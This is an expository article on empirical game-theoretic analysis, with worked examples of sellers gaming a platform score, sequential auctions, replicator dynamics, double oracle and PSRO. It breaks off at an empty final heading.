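# Empirical game-theoretic analysis: letting simulated participants adapt to a new mechanism

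## Why fixed behaviour makes a simulation misjudge a new mechanism

Empirical game-theoretic analysis (EGTA) is a method for working out how people, firms or computer programs will behave under a set of rules once they have had the chance to adjust. The rules are called a *mechanism* and turn participants' actions into outcomes and payments. Examples include an auction format, a platform's ranking rule and a tax schedule. The analyst builds a simulation, runs it with many combinations of behaviour, records what each participant earns, and uses game theory to find the combinations in which no participant would want to change their own behaviour. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) lists auctions, markets, recreational games and cyber-security among the method's applications.

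The simulations are usually agent-based, meaning that every household, firm or trader is a separate part of the program with its own rule for acting. Totals such as prices, employment and the number of people infected result from the agents' interactions rather than from a single equation for the whole. *Economic World Model* (2026) treats how these agents make decisions as a modelling choice that is still central to the field. Traditionally, modellers write the rules by hand or fit them to data, and then keep them fixed.

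In a *fixed-behaviour simulation*, participants follow the same behavioural rules whatever the mechanism. These rules can still respond to events. For example, a simulated shopkeeper might cut prices by 2 per cent whenever stock piles up. But she will keep doing so after the modeller doubles the sales tax or bans discounts, because the program gives her no way to check whether the rule is still profitable.

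### The Lucas critique

Economists know the resulting error as the Lucas critique, after a 1976 paper by Robert Lucas. Sargent (1980), in *Rational Expectations and the Reconstruction of Macroeconomics*, explained it through American football. A team gets four attempts, or downs, to move the ball far enough to keep it, and if the first three fail it usually punts, or kicks the ball away to the other side. Sargent imagines a record of the Houston Oilers' season in which the team, when deep in its own half, punted on every fourth down in three games and on 93 per cent of them in another. Someone who knew nothing about football could use this record to predict punts in the next game quite well. If the league then allowed six downs, the record would still be accurate but the prediction would fail, because no team would punt on fourth down with two more attempts to come.

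Sargent argued that the economic models of his time made this mistake with government policy. He granted that they extrapolated well while the rules stayed the same. But the models of the late 1960s failed to predict how the unprecedented deficits and money growth of the 1970s would affect output, employment and prices. A close fit to past behaviour was therefore no evidence that a model would work under new rules.

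One of his examples shows where the error gets in. A firm chooses its capital stock k in year t according to

k(t) = λ·k(t−1) − α·[τ(t) + δ·τ(t+1) + δ²·τ(t+2) + …]

where τ is the tax rate on capital, the future rates are the ones the firm expects, and λ, α and δ reflect the firm's own technology, costs and discounting. The firm cares about the whole path of future taxes. Take some illustrative numbers, which are not Sargent's: δ is 0.9, and the government's habit is such that nine tenths of any tax rise carries over into the following year. A rise of one point today then adds 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + …, or about 5.3 points, to the bracket. If the government changes its habit and makes every rise a one-off, the same rise adds 1 point. An economist who had measured the response of investment to taxes under the old habit would now overstate it about fivefold, although nothing about the firm had changed.

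*The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation* (2019) extends this concern from macroeconomics to any statistical model of economic behaviour, and *ADAGE* (Evans, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agent-based models. *ADAGE* cites a pioneering model of the housing market whose builders had to redefine the agents' behaviour after regulations changed. Machine learning alone does not solve the problem, because most of the learned agents surveyed in the paper acquire their rules under one set of conditions and must be retrained when, say, the tax rate changes.

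*Spatial-SIR with Network Structure and Behavior* (Bisin and Moro, 2021) simulates an epidemic among 26,600 people who move between homes, workplaces and a city. In one version, people ignore the infection count. In the other, a growing share stays out of the city once more than 0.1 per cent of the population is infected and moving about; at 1 per cent, roughly a quarter stay away. Some firms and schools react similarly. By the end, 88 per cent of the population had recovered or died in the first version, against 77 per cent in the second. An authority that ignored this response when setting lockdown thresholds would lock down more strictly than hospital capacity required, and might still see hospitals overrun after reopening. Both percentages come from a model, so the gap measures the effect of ignoring the response, not a forecasting error in any real epidemic. Even in the second version,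 people follow a fixed formula that responds to infections but stays the same under every lockdown rule.

### Two sellers and a score

In this constructed example, two sellers trade on a platform that has so far paid each of them a flat 10. To reward quality, the platform decides to score each seller and split the same total of 20 in proportion to the scores. Each seller can either "serve", which means doing the job well, or "game", which means tuning everything to the measurement. Serving produces a score of 10 and value to customers of 10. Gaming produces a score of 14 and value to customers of 4, and it costs the seller 1.

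Under the flat payment, gaming cost 1 and earned nothing, so the platform's records show two sellers who serve. A modeller who fits the agents to those records and switches on the new rule gets a total score of 20, a real value of 20 and 10 for each seller. These results are the same as before, so the modeller would forecast that the new rule is harmless.

| What the sellers do | Payoff to A | Payoff to B | Total score | Real value |
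|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both serve | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| A games, B serves | 10.67 | 8.33 | 24 | 14 |
| Both game | 9 | 9 | 28 | 8 |

Game theory has terms for what the modeller missed. A *strategy* is a complete rule for what a participant does in every situation it may observe. Here there is only one situation, so one word, "serve" or "game", is enough to state a strategy. A bidder in a series of auctions needs a rule that covers every possible valuation and history of earlier results. A *profile* gives one strategy for each participant, and a *payoff* is what a participant gains on average from a profile. When A games and B serves, A receives 20 × 14/24 = 11.67 and has 10.67 left after the cost of 1, while B receives 8.33. When both game, their scores are equal again, so each receives 10 and has 9 left after the cost.

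A *best response* is the strategy with the highest payoff, given the other players' strategies. Against a seller who serves, gaming earns 10.67 and serving earns 10. Against a seller who games, gaming earns 9 and serving earns 8.33. Gaming is the best response in both cases, so neither seller needs to guess what the other will do.

*Regret* is the most that any one participant could gain by changing strategy alone. If u(i, s) stands for participant i's payoff in profile s, then

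regret(s) = the largest value, over all participants i and all alternative strategies s′, of u(i, s with i switched to s′) − u(i, s)

When both sellers serve, either could raise its earnings from 10 to 10.67 by switching, so the regret is 0.67. A profile with zero regret is a *Nash equilibrium*. The only one here is both sellers gaming, because a seller who went back to serving alone would drop from 9 to 8.33. An approximate equilibrium has small regret. Whether 0.67 is small is a matter of judgement, but it is less than 7 per cent of what each seller earns when both serve.

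Both sellers end up poorer than they started, so this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each participant's best choice leaves all of them worse off. The customers lose far more, with real value falling from 20 to 8. The total score rises from 20 to 28, which a platform that watched only its own scores would record as a 40 per cent improvement. The fixed-behaviour simulation shows neither the fall in value nor the rise in score.

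### Why not simply write different behaviour

The obvious repair is to make some of the agents game the mechanism, but the modeller must then decide how much gaming to include. The real value is 14 with one gaming seller and 8 with two, and a modeller could also justify simulating sellers who game on alternate days, or who start once they see a rival do it. With a hundred sellers and a dozen plausible habits, the possible forecasts vary widely. Wellman and colleagues call agent-based modelling on its own "too flexible" because some set of behaviours will produce almost any outcome. They keep the simulator because it can handle complexity, and narrow the outcomes to those that follow from what rational agents would do. "Rational" here may mean approximately rational, or rational within limits, if that suits the setting. In the two-seller example, strict rationality leaves 8 as the only forecast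 for real value.

Many agent-based modellers would object that the freedom to choose how agents behave is the reason to use their approach. Its pioneers tended to avoid strict rationality and equilibrium, and preferred tools from evolution and adaptive systems. Wellman, Kim and Duong (2013), in *Analyzing Incentives for Protocol Compliance in Complex Domains*, concede much of this. They call equilibrium a starting point for prediction and want to add behavioural theories, or anything else that predicts well in a given case. Regret is useful even to someone who doubts that people play equilibria. If a modeller's proposed behaviour has high regret, some participant is passing up money, and the modeller needs to explain why that would continue.

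Hand-written behaviour can mislead even when the mechanism stays the same. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an experiment by Brusatin and colleagues on a simulated economy with 1,000 worker-households and 100 consumer-goods firms. The firms all set prices and output by a hand-coded trend-following rule. Without changing the market's rules, the experimenters replaced some of the firms with simple learners that adjusted price and quantity according to what had earned them profit. When each learner kept its own record, the learners separated into distinct strategic groups, and market power and profits rose across the economy.

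Another proposal is to use language models as the simulated participants. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) argues that such agents are less exposed to the Lucas critique because they can reason about a changed environment, whereas conventional agents follow hard-coded rules. This is plausible, but they could reason about a new rule without finding the most profitable response to it. If they didn't think of gaming the rule, the platform would get the same wrong forecast as before.

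Adaptation does not always overturn the original forecast. In introduction-based routing, a network-security protocol, a computer accepts new connections only through introductions from computers it already deals with, and it keeps reputation scores for those computers. Earlier simulations had found such networks highly resistant to attack when every non-malicious computer followed the protocol. Wellman and colleagues then let the computers depart from it where that served their own interests. They found substantial but not universal compliance in equilibrium, enough to preserve the protocol's security goals. The earlier forecast was therefore roughly right, but the simulations behind it could not have shown that compliance would hold, because they assumed it.

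The method grew out of research on automated trading. Armantier and colleagues described an empirical game over a limited set of strategies in 2000, and William Walsh estimated one by simulation in his 2001 doctoral thesis on bidding in supply chains. Walsh joined a group at IBM, and their 2002 paper studied pricing and bidding games with up to twenty agents and three strategies. According to Wellman and colleagues, it was the first paper to argue explicitly for equilibrium analysis of games derived from simulation. Wellman named the method in *Methods for Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2006), and a group at the University of Michigan developed it over the next two decades, often using data from trading-agent tournaments. One of the group's early studies helped explain why agents in the 2003 supply-chain tournament repeatedly cut prices to ruinous levels. In 2017 Lanctot and colleagues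 at DeepMind introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which produce new strategies by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by reward. PSRO drew many machine learning researchers to the method.

### From the payoff table to the real situation

In the two-seller example, a formula gives every payoff exactly. A realistic simulator gives only average payoffs over a limited number of runs, for the strategies that somebody thought to include. The table of these averages, or a model fitted to it, is the *empirical game*. The *restricted game* has the same strategies but no sampling error. Suppose that random demand changes a seller's takings by several units from one run to the next. A few unlucky runs can then make gaming look worse than serving, and the analyst will report an honest equilibrium that does not exist. A similar error can arise when the analyst skips some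 profiles to save time and guesses their payoffs from neighbouring ones. More runs reduce both problems.

Running more simulations does not correct for missing strategies. The *base game* contains every strategy that the simulator permits, and the restricted game usually contains only a tiny fraction of them. Suppose the two sellers could also buy fake reviews, which give a score of 20 and no real value at a cost of 2. Against a rival who games, this earns 20 × 20/34 − 2 = 9.76, more than the 9 from gaming. The profile in which both game therefore has zero regret in the restricted game but regret of 0.76 in the larger one. Adding strategies can introduce profitable deviations but cannot remove any, so a profile's regret in the restricted game is a lower bound on its regret in the base game. Wellman and colleagues give an auction example in which three bidders may offer 30, 50 or 70 per cent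 of what a good would add to their winnings. In the only pure-strategy equilibrium, everyone offers 30 per cent. Because that is the lowest offer allowed, the table does not show whether 20 per cent would have been better.

The *underlying game* is the real situation that the simulator imitates. It differs from the base game wherever the programmer left something out or got something wrong. For example, real sellers might leave the platform, or customers might notice the fall in quality and leave first. An analyst could solve the base game perfectly and still be wrong about the platform, and would need evidence from outside the simulator to find out.

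### When adaptation is worth adding

Letting participants adapt takes computing time and requires the modeller to specify what each of them wants, so it is worth doing only if it might change the answer. For that to happen, some participant must be able to gain by behaving differently. In the two-seller example, gaming raises a seller's share of the prize by 1.67 before costs, whatever the rival does. Gaming costs 1, so a seller gains by doing it. If it cost 2, both sellers would keep serving and the fixed-behaviour simulation would be correct. A short calculation like this can sometimes show whether adaptation matters, provided it includes the form of gaming the sellers would actually use.

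The participants must also be able to discover the gain. A seller who tries gaming for a month sees takings rise from 10 to 10.67, after costs. That rise is obvious in a steady market, but it could take years of trials to notice if takings swing by several units a month. A seller who reads the scoring rule can calculate the gain without trials. Macroeconomists make a similar argument. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites the view that some policy changes have such modest effects that the public would take a long time to learn that anything had changed. It concludes that forecasts built on past behaviour remain of interest when the departures from normal policy are small and the horizon is not too long.

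Finally, participants need time to adjust. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) distinguishes interventions that people see as a disturbance within a stable regime from those they see as a change that alters how they decide, and notes that a temporary measure confined to a short window leaves less room for the second kind. A two-week pilot of the platform's new score, run in place of the simulation, would be such a measure. Sellers who know that the pilot ends in two weeks have little reason to rebuild their business around the score, so the platform would learn very little from two weeks of honest service about the following year under a permanent rule.

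## Building a game from simulation runs and solving it

An analyst who thinks that adaptation could change the forecast needs a payoff table like the one for the two sellers, but must fill it in from a simulator instead of a formula. The procedure has six steps:

1. Define the participants, what each of them knows privately, and what each of them earns.
2. Choose a first set of strategies.
3. Simulate profiles made from those strategies, many times each.
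4. Average the payoffs for each profile.
5. Solve the resulting empirical game by looking for profiles with little or no regret.
6. Confirm each solution by simulating every profile in which one participant switches strategy.

In their routing study, Wellman and colleagues recommend starting with only the most salient strategies, solving the small game they form, and using the result to decide which strategies to add next.

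### Participants, private information and first strategies

Search engines auction the advertising slots on a results page. Vorobeychik (2012), in *Simulation-Based Game Theoretic Analysis of Keyword Auctions with Low-Dimensional Bidding Strategies*, modelled advertisers who each know what a click is worth to them but know only the distribution of their rivals' values. Nobody knows the quality scores, which reflect how likely users are to click on each advertisement. An advertiser in slot s earns

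payoff = e·c(s)·(v − p)

where e is its quality score, c(s) is the click rate of the slot, v is its value per click and p is the price it pays per click.

Vorobeychik and Wellman (2008), in *Stochastic Search Methods for Nash Equilibrium Approximation in Simulation-Based Games*, treat the simulator as a black box. The analyst puts in one strategy for each participant and gets back one noisy set of payoffs, which is correct on average. Where participants have private information, each run first draws that information at random and then plays the game out. After k runs of profile s, with results x₁ to x_k, the estimate is the plain average:

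û(s) = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_k) / k

This average covers all the values a participant might have, so the table shows which bidding rule is best overall. A bidder with an unusually low value might prefer a different one.

A bidding rule can attach any bid to any value, so the analyst has to limit which rules to consider. Vorobeychik had his advertisers bid a fixed fraction of their value, because many simpler auctions have equilibria of that form. For example, in a sealed-bid auction for one item, where the winner pays its own bid and values are uniformly distributed, each of four bidders offers three quarters of its value in equilibrium. When he let the fraction fall as the value rises, welfare (the total gain from the auction) changed little. This supports using the simpler rule for questions about welfare, at least in his model.

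Initial strategies can also come from experts' rules of thumb, known benchmarks such as past tournament entries, or a grid of settings for one rule. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) describes deriving initial strategies from distinct styles of play that appear while the game is running.

### Three bidders and three goods

The auction in the survey by Wellman and colleagues is small enough to solve by hand. A seller auctions three goods of the same kind, one after another, to three bidders. The highest sealed bid wins each good, and the winner pays what it bid. Each bidder offers a fraction, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, of the value the good would add to what it has already won. Suppose, for illustration, that a bidder values one good at 60 and two together at 100. Once it has won one, the next is worth 40 to it, and at a fraction of 0.5 it bids 20. The rule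 is short-sighted because it ignores the chance of buying a later good for less.

The authors ran 10,000 simulations of each distinct profile and obtained these average payoffs:

| Bidders at 0.3 | Payoff to each | Bidders at 0.5 | Payoff to each | Bidders at 0.7 | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.5 | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| 2 | 44.7 | 1 | 44.2 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 39.8 | 0 | – | 1 | 28.9 |
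| 1 | 36.9 | 2 | 40.9 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 32.0 | 1 | 37.6 | 1 | 27.0 |
| 1 | 28.0 | 0 | – | 2 | 25.6 |
| 0 | – | 3 | 36.8 | 0 | – |
| 0 | – | 2 | 33.3 | 1 | 25.6 |
| 0 | – | 1 | 29.9 | 2 | 23.9 |
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 3 | 22.0 |

This layout is a *heuristic payoff table*. Each row gives the number of bidders using each strategy and what each of them earns. Three bidders with three strategies can form 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 profiles, but the table needs only ten rows because the game is symmetric. All bidders have the same options and draw their values from the same distribution, so it doesn't matter which of them uses 0.5. For example, the three profiles in which one bidder uses 0.5 and the others use 0.3 become one row. In a market with buyers and sellers, the analyst can treat buyers as interchangeable with each other, do the same for sellers, and count each group separately. Even so, the table grows quickly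 with more participants and strategies.

The simulator can be checked using the payoffs when all three bidders use the same fraction. The bidder with the highest marginal value then wins each good, whatever the fraction is, so the goods should go to the same bidders at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and only the price should change. A bidder at 0.3 keeps 70 per cent of the value it wins, so that value must average 51.5/0.7 = 73.6. The same calculation gives 36.8/0.5 = 73.6 at 0.5 and 22.0/0.3 = 73.3 at 0.7. Rounding and chance would explain a difference this small, but a large one would have pointed to a programming error.

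Sorting the payoffs by what the other two bidders do makes the game easier to solve. *Data Structures for Deviation Payoffs* (Wiedenbeck and Brinkman, 2023) recommends storing payoffs this way in large games too, because it leaves no blank cells.

| The other two bid | Payoff from 0.3 | Payoff from 0.5 | Payoff from 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 51.5 | 44.2 | 28.9 |
| 0.3 and 0.5 | 44.7 | 40.9 | 27.0 |
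| 0.3 and 0.7 | 39.8 | 37.6 | 25.6 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 36.9 | 36.8 | 25.6 |
| 0.5 and 0.7 | 32.0 | 33.3 | 23.9 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 28.0 | 29.9 | 22.0 |

Bidding 0.7 earns the least in every row, so no rational bidder would choose it. Once bidders know that their rivals won't bid 0.7, only the first, second and fourth rows matter. In those rows 0.3 earns more than 0.5, by 7.3, 3.8 and 0.1, so bidders rule out 0.5 as well. That leaves the profile in which everyone bids 0.3 and earns 51.5, which is the only equilibrium in pure strategies (those without randomising).

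In every other profile, at least one bidder can earn more by switching strategies. Suppose one bidder uses 0.3 and the other two use 0.7. Each bidder using 0.7 earns 25.6. If one of them switches to 0.3, it faces rivals using 0.3 and 0.7 and earns 39.8. The gain of 14.2 is the regret of the original profile because no bidder could gain more by switching alone.

The margin of 0.1 may be due to sampling error. If the true payoffs slightly favoured 0.5, everyone bidding 0.5 would be a second equilibrium, with a payoff of 36.8 instead of 51.5. The equilibrium at 0.3 is much less sensitive to sampling error, since a bidder who switches from 0.3 to 0.5 loses 7.3.

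### Replicator dynamics

Elimination works only if some strategy is worse than another whatever the other players do. Rock-paper-scissors has no such strategy, and in its only equilibrium each player uses a *mixed strategy*, picking at random with fixed probabilities. A symmetric game with a finite number of strategies always has an equilibrium in which everyone uses the same mixture, though it may be hard to find.

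A common way to look for one is *replicator dynamics*, which comes from evolutionary biology. The analyst starts with some mixture and repeatedly raises the probability of strategies that earn more than average. Let p(j) be the probability of strategy j, and U(j) the expected payoff to one bidder who plays j while all the others draw from the mixture. The average payoff Ū is the sum of p(j)·U(j) over all strategies. Each step then applies

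new p(j) = p(j) × [1 + α·(U(j) − Ū)]

where α sets the size of the step.

Start the auction with a probability of one third for each fraction. The two rivals then both bid 0.3 with probability 1/9, and likewise for 0.5 and 0.7, while each unequal pair has probability 2/9 because either rival could be the higher bidder. The payoff from bidding 0.3 is

U(0.3) = (51.5 + 36.9 + 28.0)/9 + 2 × (44.7 + 39.8 + 32.0)/9 = 38.8

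The same calculation gives 37.2 for 0.5 and 25.5 for 0.7, and the average is 33.8. With α = 0.05, the probability of 0.3 rises to 1/3 × (1 + 0.05 × 5.0), or about 41.7 per cent. Two more steps, each with newly calculated payoffs, give the following probabilities in per cent:

| | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| After step 1 | 41.7 | 38.9 | 19.5 |
| After step 2 | 49.9 | 41.5 | 8.6 |
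| After step 3 | 57.1 | 40.3 | 2.6 |

The probability of 0.5 rises at first because 0.5 earns more than the average payoff, which bidders at 0.7 pull down. By the third step few bidders remain at 0.7, and the probability of 0.5 starts to fall. The process is heading for the same answer as elimination, with strategies dropping out in roughly the same order. The step size needs care, because with α = 0.2 the first step would give 0.7 a negative probability.

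Replicator dynamics can also cycle without converging. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) gives an example from Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players each divide 100 soldiers among five battlefields and the larger force wins each field. An even split of 20 per field loses three fields to the split 1, 32, 33, 1, 33. That split loses three fields to 10, 10, 35, 35, 10, which in turn loses three to the even split. The dynamics circle around a mixed equilibrium of these three strategies.

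Even a run that settles may not have reached an equilibrium. The update multiplies the old probability, so a strategy that starts with probability zero stays there. If every bidder in the auction starts with strategy 0.5, nothing ever changes, although a bidder who switched to 0.3 would earn 0.1 more. A game may also have several equilibria, and the starting point determines which one the dynamics reach. For example, two friends who want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers could settle on either concert.

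For these reasons analysts run replicator dynamics from many starting mixtures, compute the regret of each end point, and have a second solver available. Wiedenbeck and Brinkman recommend gradient descent. It adds up the gains from every strategy that beats the average (5.0 + 3.3 = 8.3 at the start of the auction example) and adjusts the mixture to reduce that sum towards zero. In one game with 100 players and three actions, the two methods together found eleven approximate equilibria. Both found three of them, replicator dynamics found another two, and gradient descent found the other six.

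Neither method is guaranteed to find an equilibrium. Some algorithms are, but they take many orders of magnitude longer, so running the faster ones repeatedly is usually a better use of time.

### A game with no pure equilibrium

The supply-chain tournament for trading agents is a larger example of the procedure. In each game, six programs act as computer manufacturers, buying components and selling PCs over 220 simulated days. In *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game*, Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman (2007) treated six programs that research teams had entered in the 2005 tournament as strategies. They assigned strategies to pairs of manufacturers, which cut the number of profiles from 462 to 56, and ran at least 28 valid games of each profile. They discarded any game in which a program had failed to send a message on six or more days, since a network fault could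 otherwise be mistaken for a bad strategy.

None of the 56 profiles was an equilibrium. Following the best single deviation from any profile always led into a cycle among three fairly stable profiles, so a search that used only this rule would never have stopped. Seven runs of replicator dynamics followed, one with all six programs and six that each left out a different program. The full run reached a mixed equilibrium in which the program GoBlueOval had no share. As expected, leaving that program out did not change the result.

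They also found that every program did badly against many copies of itself. A tournament could easily fail to reveal this, because each team enters only one program. This matters for forecasting because a strategy that wins against a mix of other strategies may attract imitators and then stop doing well.

### Solving a table with missing rows

Checking a suspected equilibrium takes much less simulation than filling in the whole table. In the three-bidder auction, an analyst who suspects that everyone will bid 0.3 needs only three of the ten rows. These give the payoff when everyone bids 0.3 (51.5) and the payoffs to a bidder who alone switches to 0.5 (44.2) or 0.7 (28.9).

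Disproving a candidate equilibrium can take even less data. Wellman and colleagues give some of the rows for a version with five bidders. When all five bid 0.3, each earns 37.6, but one who switches to 0.5 earns 39.2. Everyone bidding 0.3 is therefore no longer an equilibrium, whatever the missing rows contain. With more rivals, bidding so low evidently loses too many goods.

A mixed candidate requires more rows. If bidders mix 0.3 and 0.5, the analyst needs seven of the ten rows: the four that contain only those fractions, and the three in which one bidder uses 0.7 and the other two use any combination of 0.3 and 0.5.

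To find a candidate to check, the analyst can use subgame search, which solves small, fully simulated parts of the table and tests each solution against the strategies left out. Suppose the analyst has simulated only the four rows containing 0.5 and 0.7. There, 0.5 always earns more, so the candidate is everyone at 0.5, with a payoff of 36.8. The analyst then simulates one bidder switching to 0.3, who earns 36.9, which refutes the candidate. The analyst adds 0.3 to the set and simulates the two missing rows that contain only 0.3 and 0.5. The candidate is now everyone at 0.3, and simulating one more row, with a single bidder at 0.7, confirms it. The search has used eight of the ten rows, and the saving grows in larger games.

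The tolerance can change the result. An analyst who accepts any regret up to 0.5 would confirm the first candidate after five rows, because a gain of 0.1 is within the limit. The search would stop at a payoff of 36.8 and never reach the exact equilibrium at 51.5. Everyone at 0.5 is a valid approximate equilibrium, but a seller using it to forecast revenue would get a very different number than from the exact one. Continuing the search after the first success is therefore worthwhile. Vorobeychik kept all profiles with estimated regret below a threshold, usually 0.005 or 0.01, and averaged their outcomes. He found that choosing only the profile with the lowest estimated regret made the result too sensitive to noise, and admitted that setting the threshold was "still a bit of an art".

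*Minimum-regret-first search* works with single profiles instead of parts of the table. For each simulated profile, it records the largest gain found so far from deviating, which is a lower bound on the profile's regret because untried deviations might gain more. The algorithm repeatedly takes the profile with the lowest bound and simulates another deviation from it. If the gain exceeds the bound, the bound rises and the search may move to another profile. Once the algorithm has tried every deviation from a profile, the bound is the exact regret and the profile is confirmed.

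Jordan, Vorobeychik and Wellman (2008), in *Searching for Approximate Equilibria in Empirical Games*, tested this algorithm on artificial games with exact payoffs. In games with five players, five strategies each and completely random payoffs, it explored an average of 53 per cent of the profiles, or about 1,670 of 3,125, before confirming an equilibrium. That average covers only games that had a pure equilibrium. Checking a known equilibrium would have taken 21 profiles. In congestion games, where players choose among shared facilities and their payoffs depend on how many others choose the same ones, the algorithm needed only 0.15 per cent of 65,536 profiles, or about 98, which is not far above the minimum of 61.

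The difference comes from how the payoffs are related. In a random game, a good deviation from one profile gives the analyst no information about the next. In a congestion game, a player who moves to a better facility brings the whole group closer to equilibrium. Simulated markets probably fall in between. The results for random games are also less discouraging than they look, because the algorithm confirmed low-regret profiles much earlier than exact equilibria.

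A single unsimulated profile can prevent the analyst from finding the equilibrium. Wellman and colleagues describe a three-player game with strategies A, B and C in which the analyst has simulated every profile except the one where each player uses a different strategy. With only A and B available, everyone plays A, but C is then the best reply. With only B and C, everyone plays B, but A is the best reply. With only A and C, everyone plays C, but B is the best reply. None of these outcomes is an equilibrium of the full game. The equilibrium is a mixture of all three strategies, which the analyst cannot compute without the missing profile's payoffs. In the worst case, then, the analyst has to simulate every profile.

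### Predicting payoffs instead of simulating them

Instead of leaving rows blank, the analyst can estimate them from the rows already simulated. This is ordinary regression from profiles to payoffs. Suppose the analyst of the three-bidder auction wants to add a fraction of 0.4. The simplest estimate averages the payoffs at 0.3 and 0.5. Against two rivals at 0.3, those fractions earn 51.5 and 44.2, so the prediction for 0.4 is 47.85. When Wellman and colleagues simulated the profile 10,000 times, they got 50.48. For a bidder at 0.3 facing one rival at 0.4 and another at 0.3, interpolation gave 48.1 and simulation gave 47.2.

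Both errors are small compared with the payoffs, but regret depends on differences between payoffs. The first prediction implies that switching from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers a bidder's payoff by 3.65, while in simulation the switch lowers it by only 1.02. Everyone playing 0.3 is an equilibrium either way, but by a much smaller margin than predicted.

A more basic weakness of interpolation is that it always puts the payoff at 0.4 between the payoffs at 0.3 and 0.5, so it could never have shown that 0.4 was better than both. A curved model can find a peak between two simulated fractions. Against rivals at 0.3, the payoffs at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 are 51.5, 50.48 and 44.2, and the parabola through them peaks at a fraction of about 0.33, with a payoff of about 51.7. If that is right, a bidder could gain about 0.2 by raising its bids slightly, and everyone bidding at 0.3 would no longer be an exact equilibrium.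 Three points are weak evidence for a curve, so the next step should be to simulate 0.33.

Researchers have built more elaborate models on the same principle. Some use neural networks, and some directly predict the payoff against a whole mixture, which replicator dynamics requires. Others exploit structure, such as when each participant's payoff depends only on a few neighbours. The survey describes a method by Shao and colleagues that estimates missing payoffs conservatively, so that the solver favours equilibria that the simulations support well. This helps because a solver looks for profiles that nobody would want to leave, and a model that underestimates the payoff from leaving will create false ones. Simulating the chosen profile and its deviations exposes such errors, and takes little computation when the profile involves only a few strategies.

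## Searching for strategies nobody wrote in advance

In the three-bidder auction, a curve through three payoffs suggested a better strategy that was missing from the table. This doesn't work in most simulators. A seller on a platform, for example, can change prices, descriptions, delivery times and reviews all at once, so nobody can find the best combination by looking at a curve.

Analysts therefore put the solving step inside a loop. They solve the current empirical game, search the base game for a strategy that earns more against that solution, add it to the table, simulate the new profiles and solve again. Phelps and colleagues first automated the search in 2006, according to *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2022). They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and alters the best performers. According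 to Wellman and colleagues, it searched the settings of a trading rule for double auctions, where buyers and sellers both submit offers, and scored each candidate against the equilibrium of the current empirical game. In 2009 Schvartzman and Wellman used reinforcement learning for the same step.

### Double oracle

McMahan, Gordon and Blum published the basic version of the loop earlier, in 2003, for a planner facing an adversary, and called it *double oracle*. Each of the two players has an oracle, a procedure that returns a best response to any mixture of the opponent's strategies.

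In the earlier example, each of the two sellers can serve, game the score or buy fake reviews. The analyst starts with a table that contains only serving, where each seller earns 10. The oracle then tries every strategy against a rival who serves. Gaming earns 10.67, and fake reviews earn 20 × 20/30 − 2 = 11.33, so fake reviews go into the table. Buying them pays more than serving, whichever of the two the rival does, so in the new equilibrium both sellers buy reviews and earn 8. When the oracle searches again, against a rival with fake reviews, gaming earns 20 × 14/34 − 1 = 7.24 and serving earns 6.67. The search ends because both are below 8.

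Double oracle has found the equilibrium of the base game by adding one strategy, and it never added gaming to the table. The forecast of real value to customers also falls, from 8 with only serving and gaming to 0 when fake reviews are available.

The result is exact because the oracle checked every strategy the simulator permits. In any game with a finite number of strategies, the loop must end at a Nash equilibrium, though it may have to add every strategy first. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that the number of rounds grows exponentially in some games with hidden information and many moves. The more immediate obstacle is that an oracle can easily check three strategies, but not every rule that a bidder might apply to every valuation and price history.

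### PSRO line by line

PSRO replaces the perfect oracle with a learner that finds a good response, though not necessarily the best one. It also estimates payoffs by simulation, and it lets the analyst train against mixtures other than the equilibrium. Smith, Anthony and Wellman (2021), in *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response*, set out the algorithm in a few lines of pseudocode, which amount to this:

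1. Give each participant some initial strategies, simulate every profile, and take an even mixture as the first training target.
2. For each participant, start a new learner. In every simulated episode, draw the other participants' strategies from the target, play the episode out, and let the learner update from its reward.
3. After many episodes, freeze the learner and add it to that participant's strategies.
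4. Simulate the profiles that have no payoffs yet.
5. Compute a new target from the larger table.
6. Go back to step 2, unless the stopping rule applies.

In the three-bidder auction, the learner in step 2 would typically be a neural network. It takes in whatever the bidder can observe, such as its own values, the goods it has won and past prices, and outputs a probability for each possible bid. After each auction, the training algorithm raises the probability of bids that led to higher earnings. The network does not have to bid a fixed fraction of value, so it could learn to bid low for the first good because two more are coming, which none of the hand-written rules could do.

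The other bidders' strategies stay fixed while the learner trains, so the problem it faces does not change. If the target is a mixture of strategies, the opponents can vary between episodes, and the learner is not told which ones it has drawn. Smith and colleagues point out that this hidden variation makes training harder. They also note that each new learner starts from scratch, although it will often meet opponents that earlier learners have faced.

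Step 4 takes longer with every round. In a two-player game with k strategies each, one new strategy per player adds 2k + 1 profiles, so going from ten strategies to eleven adds 21. In the symmetric three-bidder auction, a fourth strategy raises the number of rows from ten to twenty. Konicki and colleagues get more out of each simulation by recording some of the events within it. For example, every run that reaches a random event helps estimate its probability, whichever profile the run belonged to. They prove that payoffs estimated this way are, with high probability, more accurate than plain averages over the same runs.

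The search usually stops after a fixed number of rounds or when estimated regret falls below a threshold. Both rules are weaker than double oracle's, because a learner that finds no improvement may have trained badly. Bighashdel and colleagues call a profile a "resource-bounded" Nash equilibrium if such a search finds no profitable deviation from it with the computing power available. Separate tests can show how much to trust the profile.

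### When new strategies increase regret

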